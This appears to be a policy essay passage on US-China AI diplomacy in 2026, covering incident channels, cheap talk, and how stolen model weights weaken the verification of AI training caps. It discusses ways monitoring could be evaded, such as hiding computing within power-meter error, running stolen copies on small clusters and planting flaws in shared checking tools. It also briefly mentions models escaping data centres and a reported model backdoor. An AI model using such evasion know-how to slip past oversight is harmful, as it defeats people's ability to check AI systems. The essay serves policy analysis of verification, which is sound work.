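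Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day, Bessent described what he considered one of the trip's main achievements. He said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first rule would prevent an AI system from choosing even a minor target by itself, while the second might allow it.

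The Chinese account was vaguer. Global Times (2026), relying on the state news agency Xinhua, reported Xi's call for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but did not mention a military agreement. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The Lima statement was narrower, but the White House had published its wording.

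By early December the two governments had announced no further AI agreement, though other talks continued. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and naval officers met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported on 3 December that the two militaries were making slow progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. It also reported that Trump and Xi were preparing to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami that month.

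### A line that both sides want

A sceptic can accept that spies cannot steal a hotline and still object that it gives the leading country no leverage. If both governments want the hotline, neither will make concessions to get the other to join. Talks about it therefore benefit both sides but do not help the Americans obtain anything else, such as limits on Chinese weapons.

This is largely correct, and it limits what early talks can achieve. A hotline would disappoint Americans who wanted to use the lead in AI to obtain Chinese concessions. But this objection is separate from the one about leaks, because a hotline would provide no more leverage if every American secret were safe. It can still be worth having, as the hotline to Moscow was in 1967.

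The sceptic's claim is also less true when one government wants the channel more than the other. Suppose it would be worth 8 points to the United States and 2 to China. If they split the joint gain equally, each would get 5, so China could ask for concessions worth 3 points in return for taking part. Karson and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, name this as a key American concern about the channel they propose in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They think the best protection is for both governments to see roughly the same danger. In the example, if each valued the channel at 5 points, neither would owe the other concessions.

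The history of the 1963 hotline fits their argument. Before the Cuban crisis, the Soviet government tied better communications to the rest of its disarmament programme. Afterwards, it signed an agreement on the hotline alone. The crisis probably made the hotline too valuable to withhold over other demands, though the documents FAS reproduces do not establish this.

Chinese officials have recently shown more concern about AI accidents. Karson and Koh note that Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control", and that a 2025 national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. A leak might increase this concern, because if Chinese laboratories obtained and ran American models, Beijing would have to worry about those models escaping from its own data centres. It might then want a crisis channel as much as Washington does and have less reason to demand concessions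 in return.

A government can also gain leverage by threatening to withdraw from a channel, because spies cannot steal its participation. According to Karson and Koh, calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. In August 2022 China suspended meetings on maritime safety after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that the meetings did not resume until April 2024.

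These failures partly explain the design that Karson and Koh recommend. They want civilian agencies to run the AI channel because they think governments are more likely to cut military contacts in a political dispute. For the American side, they suggest the State Department, with technical support from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Staff would exchange ordinary technical information between emergencies so that both sides get used to answering. American negotiators in 1962, by contrast, proposed reserving the Moscow line for emergencies. Routine contact suits a relationship in which the emergency lines have gone unanswered. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) also recommends that Washington and Beijing form a habit of talking before they need it.

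### Cheap talk and export controls

Another objection is that Chinese officials can easily make promises about safety while pursuing other aims. At Geneva they pressed the Americans about export controls on AI chips. A sceptic could conclude that Beijing regards talks on norms as another chance to bargain over technology.

That reading of Geneva is fair, but the Chinese side did not get what it wanted. The Americans kept the chip controls, and Beijing still agreed to a norm six months later, when the two presidents made their statement on nuclear weapons. Singer thinks Chinese interest in AI safety has also become more serious since then. He cites the Shanghai AI Lab, which developed its own tests for extreme risks and got results that an Anthropic co-founder called similar to his company's.

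How much cheap talk matters depends on the subject. Some agreements only coordinate behaviour. Suppose two governments must each choose which of two phone lines to monitor for warnings, and each gains 2 points if they choose the same line and nothing otherwise. An announcement is easy to make but still believable, because a government that lied about its choice would only miss the other's calls. Agreeing on contact points, translated terms and a report format is mostly coordination of this kind.

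A government that promises to keep humans involved in military decisions might gain by secretly giving its own weapons more autonomy while its rival keeps the same promise. In that case the rival learns little from an unsupported promise, as Fearon's model of costless messages implies. The Lima and Shenzhen statements are therefore weaker than an agreement on whom to call, even though they concern a more important subject.

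A warning sent through the channel raises a similar doubt, because a government that had ordered an attack could call it an accident. Suppose Chinese engineers find an American AI agent inside a power company's network, and Beijing thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. If Washington would claim an accident in either case, its call gives Beijing no reason to change that estimate. But if the call comes with technical records that an innocent government could always produce and a guilty one could fake convincingly only one time in five, convincing records should raise Beijing's estimate of the chance of an accident from 50 to 83 per cent.

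Regular contact before a crisis would help Chinese specialists judge such records, because they would have seen what normal reports look like. Xiao worries that without it, governments would have too little time and information to tell a technical failure from an attack. American secrets do not help with this. For a call to be credible, American officials need to be willing to show some of the evidence, and excessive secrecy makes that harder.

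Nonbinding talk can also hide a disagreement over who sets the rules. In *China-US launch AI dialogue*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incidents and testing, but says China would not accept a passive place in a risk assessment system defined by the United States alone. A rival may promise to follow a norm that the leader wrote alone, but it will have less reason to keep that promise.

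### Agreements with a thief

The last objection concerns trust. Sceptics may say that even if the United States has something to discuss with China, nobody can set norms with a government that steals, because it will presumably break those norms too.

In 2026 accusations of theft did not stop the talks. Three weeks after the White House issued its April memorandum on distillation, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start the AI dialogue. In the summer, during the dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3, Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Xiao. American security agencies published their advisory in September. Later that month the two governments agreed to the incident channel, which Bessent had pressed for in meetings with Chinese officials before the summit.

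In November the New York Times reported that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, had had an affair with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The Chinese foreign ministry called the spying accusations groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to think company secrets or national security had been compromised. Huang resigned before the Shenzhen meeting (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump and Xi met anyway, and Bessent said the allegations did not come up. No public evidence shows that the woman passed on any secrets, so the episode is better evidence of whether talks can survive a spying scandal than of whether they can survive a proven theft.

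The order of events also does not show that accusations of spying have no effect. Without them, the two governments might have agreed on more, such as a shared definition of an incident. Xiao thinks the cycle of accusations and restrictions could undermine the dialogue. She notes that Alibaba stopped its staff from using Claude after a Chinese government database reported what it called a backdoor in the model. The two sides may also have been willing to keep talking because they were risking so little. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the September summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it set up.

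Exposed spying has also wrecked talks. In May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and Khrushchev walked out of a summit in Paris two weeks later. Three years later, the two governments agreed to the hotline, although each was still spying on the other and Soviet officials had recently lied to Kennedy about missiles in Cuba. A government can benefit from a line that prevents an accidental war even if its partner is dishonest, as long as the partner answers.

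The AI agreements also have less political protection than their survival suggests. Ng quotes Trump telling Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Neither president has had to persuade Congress to approve a binding AI treaty with China. Congress tightened atomic secrecy after the Canadian spy case, and a congressional committee's accusations preceded the end of the laboratory exchanges. Legislators would have much more to object to in an agreement that gave American money, chips or technical data to a joint safety programme than in a telephone line.

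## How leakage affects the verification of agreements

A crisis line needs little checking, because a government soon finds out whether anyone answers. A limit on training AI models needs much more. A government that suspects its rival of stealing will want to check that the rival is keeping the limit by inspecting laboratories and data centres that the rival would rather hide. Leaks make this checking easier in one respect and harder in several others.

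### What inspectors see besides weapons

Arms races are expensive, so rivals could often both gain by limiting their weapons and letting each other verify the limits. They have rarely done so. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that verification is the obstacle. An inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned missiles, for example, also learns things that would help in attacking it.

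In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might secretly build weapons and another tries to find out. A deal must meet two conditions. Under the transparency requirement, the watching state must see enough to deter cheating. Under the security requirement, it must not learn so much that it would do better by attacking or racing than by keeping the deal. If every level of openness that would deter cheating also exposes too much, the two states cannot agree, even though both would gain from a deal.

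The security requirement explains some refusals of inspections that looked like signs of guilt. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the security office that had concealed the programmes. That office also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons to hide.

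Other negotiators found limits they could check without exposing much. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build in the open and spies could follow the work. In the 1980s, the United States proposed letting inspectors for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles go anywhere at any time, then decided it did not want Soviet inspectors in its factories. The negotiators settled for narrower inspections, with a sensor at a missile factory that could identify a banned missile leaving the gate without revealing the details of permitted ones.

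### If the rival already has the secret

A leak makes the security requirement easier to meet, a benefit that the leakage objection leaves out. If China had stolen the weights of an American model, a Chinese inspector would learn nothing new from seeing them, so the United States could accept closer inspection than before the theft.

But the same leak makes the transparency requirement harder to meet, because a rival with stolen knowledge can cheat faster. Let *q* be the chance that a secret project succeeds in a given month, and *d* the chance that the watching state detects it that month if it has not succeeded. The cheat pays a monthly cost *k* and gains *G* if the project succeeds. It loses *S*, the value of the deal, if the other side finds out, either by detecting the project or by seeing the finished weapon. Leaving aside the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to later payoffs, cheating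 does not pay if

[*q* + (1 − *q*)*d*]*S* ≥ *qG* − *k*

Suppose *S* is 40, *G* is 150 and *k* is 2. If the project has a 10 per cent chance of success each month, the watching state needs a 25 per cent monthly chance of detecting it. If stolen research raises the chance of success to 20 per cent, the watching state needs a 62.5 per cent chance of detecting it. These figures are invented, but Coe and Vaynman likewise argue that states already skilled in nuclear technology need closer monitoring than others.

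A Chinese theft would therefore give the Americans less reason to close their own laboratories to inspection and more reason to demand access to Chinese ones. It would not make China more willing to open its laboratories, because its secrets would be as sensitive as before. Whether a deal becomes easier depends on which of these effects is larger, which the model alone does not determine.

The benefit also shrinks if the site holds secrets that have not leaked. A spy who copied a model in January would not have seen the one in training in June, but an inspector might. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that inspectors in a data centre could learn a lot about its hardware, weaknesses and security systems. That knowledge might help the next theft. American officials would also have to know what China had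 stolen before they could safely show it, since a wrong guess would leak new secrets.

A secret that has leaked to China may still be unknown to others. In the interwar talks, Britain resisted inspection of its land and air forces partly because it feared that France would see "the bareness of the cupboard" and stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it. Revealing the weakness to France would have done that damage even if German spies had known about it for years. AI companies similarly worry about commercial competitors. Google would not want Amazon to get the chip blueprints that Linwei Ding took, even if people in China have already read them.

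Governments could instead hand the inspections to a neutral body that reports only whether each side is complying. In principle this removes the conflict between the two requirements, but both sides have to trust the body to keep what it sees secret. The precedent in Iraq is discouraging, because the CIA penetrated the United Nations inspection teams there and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. An international AI inspectorate that handled model weights would be an obvious target for intelligence services that did not already have them.

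### Checking large training runs

An AI treaty could avoid much of this difficulty by limiting something large and visible. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose checking how countries use thousands of advanced chips over several months, roughly the scale of training or widely deploying a frontier model. They chose to track computing power because electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up too little space to find.

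Each government would declare its large clusters and what it used them for. The other side would then have to establish that the declared work was described accurately and obeyed the rules, that the known clusters did no large undeclared work, and that there were no hidden clusters. Baker and colleagues describe six ways of doing this:

- security features inside the chips, which record what they run
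- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors, such as power meters, that estimate how hard the chips are working
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work.

To protect secrets, engineers would put the model and the tests on a computer that both governments trusted and that released only a short answer, such as pass or fail, much like the sensor at the missile factory. AISI has tried a version of this with Anthropic, using chips designed to keep programs and data confidential. Baker and colleagues think that current versions of these chips can probably be hacked, and that technical verification methods will remain easy to evade until researchers make substantial progress. Governments could set up methods that rely on people, such as whistleblowing and interviews, much sooner, but these work poorly if few people know of the cheating.

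### A copied model under a training cap

All these checks depend on a country needing many chips to obtain a dangerous model, but a country that steals the weights needs far fewer. Suppose two countries agree not to train any model with more than 30,000 chip-months of computing, equal to 10,000 chips running for three months. Before the treaty took effect, a laboratory in one of them used 20,000 chips for five months, or 100,000 chip-months, to train a model that it still keeps under guard. A third country, outside the treaty, has only 2,000 chips and would need more than four years to train such a model. Its spies copy the weights instead. If each copy of the model needs eight chips, the third country can run 100 copies on 800 chips.

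If a server with eight chips draws 10 kilowatts, the original training run drew 25 megawatts, while the 100 stolen copies draw one megawatt in total. A satellite that could pick out the training site might well miss the site running the copies among ordinary data centres. The table shows how well each method would work.

| Method | In the two treaty countries | In the country with the copy |
|---|---|---|
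| Chip security features | Could record any new run above the cap | No help, unless the owner had locked the weights to approved chips |
| Devices between chips | Could compare traffic with declared work | The treaty gives no right to install them |
| Power meters and other sensors | Could reveal a large hidden run | The treaty gives no right to install them |
| Whistleblowers | Could report a secret run or the theft | Few people know about the copy |
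| Interviews | Could test the declarations | The treaty gives no right to hold them |
| Intelligence work | Could search for hidden clusters | Could find the copy, but has only a small site to look for |

If a third country obtains leaked weights, the parties to an agreement can monitor it only through intelligence work. The most useful technical measure has to be in place before the theft. Baker and colleagues suggest that a frontier model might be contained if its owner encrypted the weights so that only approved chips could unlock them. A thief's own chips could not then read the stolen file. The method does not work on a copy that was stolen unencrypted.

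Verification would not work much better if the thief were a treaty country. Whistleblowers and interviews would be weak checks because a small operation needs few accomplices, and sensors would be weak because they are imprecise. If power meters are accurate to within 5 per cent, a cluster of 20,000 chips could hide the work of 1,000, more than the 800 needed to run the 100 copies. Security features in the chips, or devices between them, might still detect the copies. Baker and colleagues concede that their plan leaves a gap here, since a frontier model may be dangerous even at a small scale.

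The checks on training would still have some value after the theft. Suppose the third country uses its copy to break into banks in one of the treaty countries. That country's government might suspect its treaty partner of secretly training a new model and passing it on. If inspectors can confirm that the partner did no such training, theft becomes a more likely explanation. A rule that each country must report thefts promptly would also help, because a government that stayed silent would look complicit. Karson and Koh propose an incident channel that the American and Chinese governments would use when non-state actors steal weights, but they would leave hostile acts by states to other bodies, so the channel might not cover a theft by a third government.

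The theft would also harm the treaty countries less than it first appears to, because the cap could not have kept such a model rare for long. If the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, the two countries could train an equally capable model within the cap after about 13 months. At MIRI's lower figure, a factor of 16, they could do so after about five months. Baker and colleagues accept that probably nobody could prevent violations at a fixed level of computing forever. They see the point of verification as giving governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defences before other countries obtain them, but stolen weights take away that time.

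The treaty countries could still keep the third country from using the copy on a large scale by watching for big purchases of chips or refusing to sell them. Each treaty country also has a reason to care how well the other guards its models. If one country's security could stop only ordinary criminals, it could honour the cap completely and the dangerous model could still be stolen.

### When each side can see the other's progress

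Leaks also reveal how far a rival has got. This might help an agreement, because frightened governments tend to imagine the worst, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that, in its model of an AI race, the danger of disaster rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities.

In their model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, there is a disaster and every team gets 0. A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 1 − *e* if a rival's does, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike one another's success. The larger μ is, the more capability matters compared with cutting corners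 on safety.

The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive.

| Enmity (*e*) | Importance of ability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability, even their own | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only when both teams are weak. If both capabilities are known, even two strong teams will cut corners when they are close in capability. More information therefore usually increases the danger, but the last row shows an exception, where there is less enmity and cutting corners helps a lot in the race.

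Armstrong and colleagues assume that the better-scoring team wins for certain. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), two states face the same choice between safety and speed, but the state that is behind may still win by luck. A number *m*, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead raises a state's chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.2 in performance wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 per cent if *m* is 6 and 98 per cent if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes the same as that of Armstrong and colleagues.

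When the model includes luck, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if the race is highly decisive. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the change comes at a decisiveness (*m*) of about 6. Below that, the two states gain more safety from discovering that they are far apart than they lose from discovering that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues say their public case covers a world in which espionage makes secrecy impossible.

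Emery-Xu and colleagues use Cold War history to illustrate how knowing a rival's progress can either slow a race or speed it up. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted of Soviet missile production, and the American air force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had four. Accurate knowledge might have slowed that race. But when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Americans learned that their rival was slightly ahead, and they sped up. The researchers chose these cases to show how the model works, so the cases do not test it.

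Whether spying calms or inflames an AI race therefore depends partly on how much a small lead is worth. If Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of a few months could decide everything, accurate reports that the other side is close would push both governments to take more risks. If several companies and countries can profit from similar models at about the same time, the same reports should do more to reassure the two governments.

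Neither model describes a theft very well. Both assume that information reaches everyone equally and leaves the teams' abilities unchanged. A thief who takes weights usually learns about the victim without the victim learning about him, and he also narrows the gap between them. The narrower gap can matter more than what he learns. With both capabilities known and *e* equal to 1, the leader in the model of Armstrong and colleagues chooses a safety level equal to its lead, up to 1. A leader 0.6 ahead accepts a 40 per cent chance of disaster, which rises to 70 per cent if a theft halves its lead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes another model, in which a laggard that is only moderately hostile holds back from using a risky technology until it has caught up. A theft could also remove that restraint by helping the laggard catch up.

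The two race models also describe only how knowledge affects rivals who have no agreement. Armstrong and colleagues think that teams could agree to take more care than competition would allow. An inspection that reported only whether the other side had kept its promise would support such an agreement without showing either government how close the race was. If negotiators fear a highly decisive race, this is another reason to prefer pass-or-fail tests over tests with published scores.

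### Habits that can start early

Governments cannot build such tests in the middle of a crisis. Bucknall and colleagues compare four kinds of technical work that rivals might share, and assess the risk that each would improve dangerous AI, help the rival more than oneself, expose other secrets or give the rival a chance to do harm. They judge verification research and writing common protocols less difficult than building shared infrastructure or evaluating models together. A method for confirming how much computing a laboratory used does not make its models better. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, such as what counts as an AI incident. The channel that was agreed in September still lacks that definition.

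The United States and the Soviet Union tested verification methods together in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. In 1974 they had agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified the treaty, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately from abroad. In August Soviet scientists brought their own instruments to the Nevada test site and measured an American explosion. In September American scientists did the same at the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. By 1990 the governments had agreed on detailed rules for checking tests, and the treaty took effect. The visitors needed to measure the size of each explosion, which they could do without learning how the bomb worked.

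A similar exercise for AI could use an old model whose weights are already public, so neither side would have anything to steal. Suppose a laboratory trains the model again on 1,000 chips for 30 days, a capacity of 30,000 chip-days, while engineers from the other country watch the power meters. If the laboratory declares 27,000 chip-days and the engineers estimate 29,500 from the meters, they have to find out whether the meters are wrong or the laboratory has hidden another job. By repeating this in both countries, the two sides would learn how far to trust the meters before a treaty depended on them. The visitors would still see the building and its equipment, so the host would do better to use a small cluster away from its best laboratory.

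A country that helps build a shared checking tool could hide a flaw in it and later use the flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find faults. Another safeguard comes from the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. It allowed only certified sensors with a fixed resolution, and the observed country could inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. Chinese officials would have a similar reason to distrust checks built into American chips, so separate devices that both sides had examined might be easier to accept.

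The 1988 experiment has the same weakness as the hotline as a precedent for early engagement. It took place 14 years after the two governments signed the treaty, when both had been testing nuclear weapons for decades. AI negotiators may have less time, since most of the technical methods that Baker and colleagues describe do not yet work reliably and will take years to develop whether or not anything has been stolen. The opportunity to use them may also come with little warning. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political change at home, such as a new leader, can lead rivals who expect deception to take a chance on an agreement with intensive verification. If engineers from both sides had already measured each other's clusters, such a leader would have methods ready to write into an agreement.
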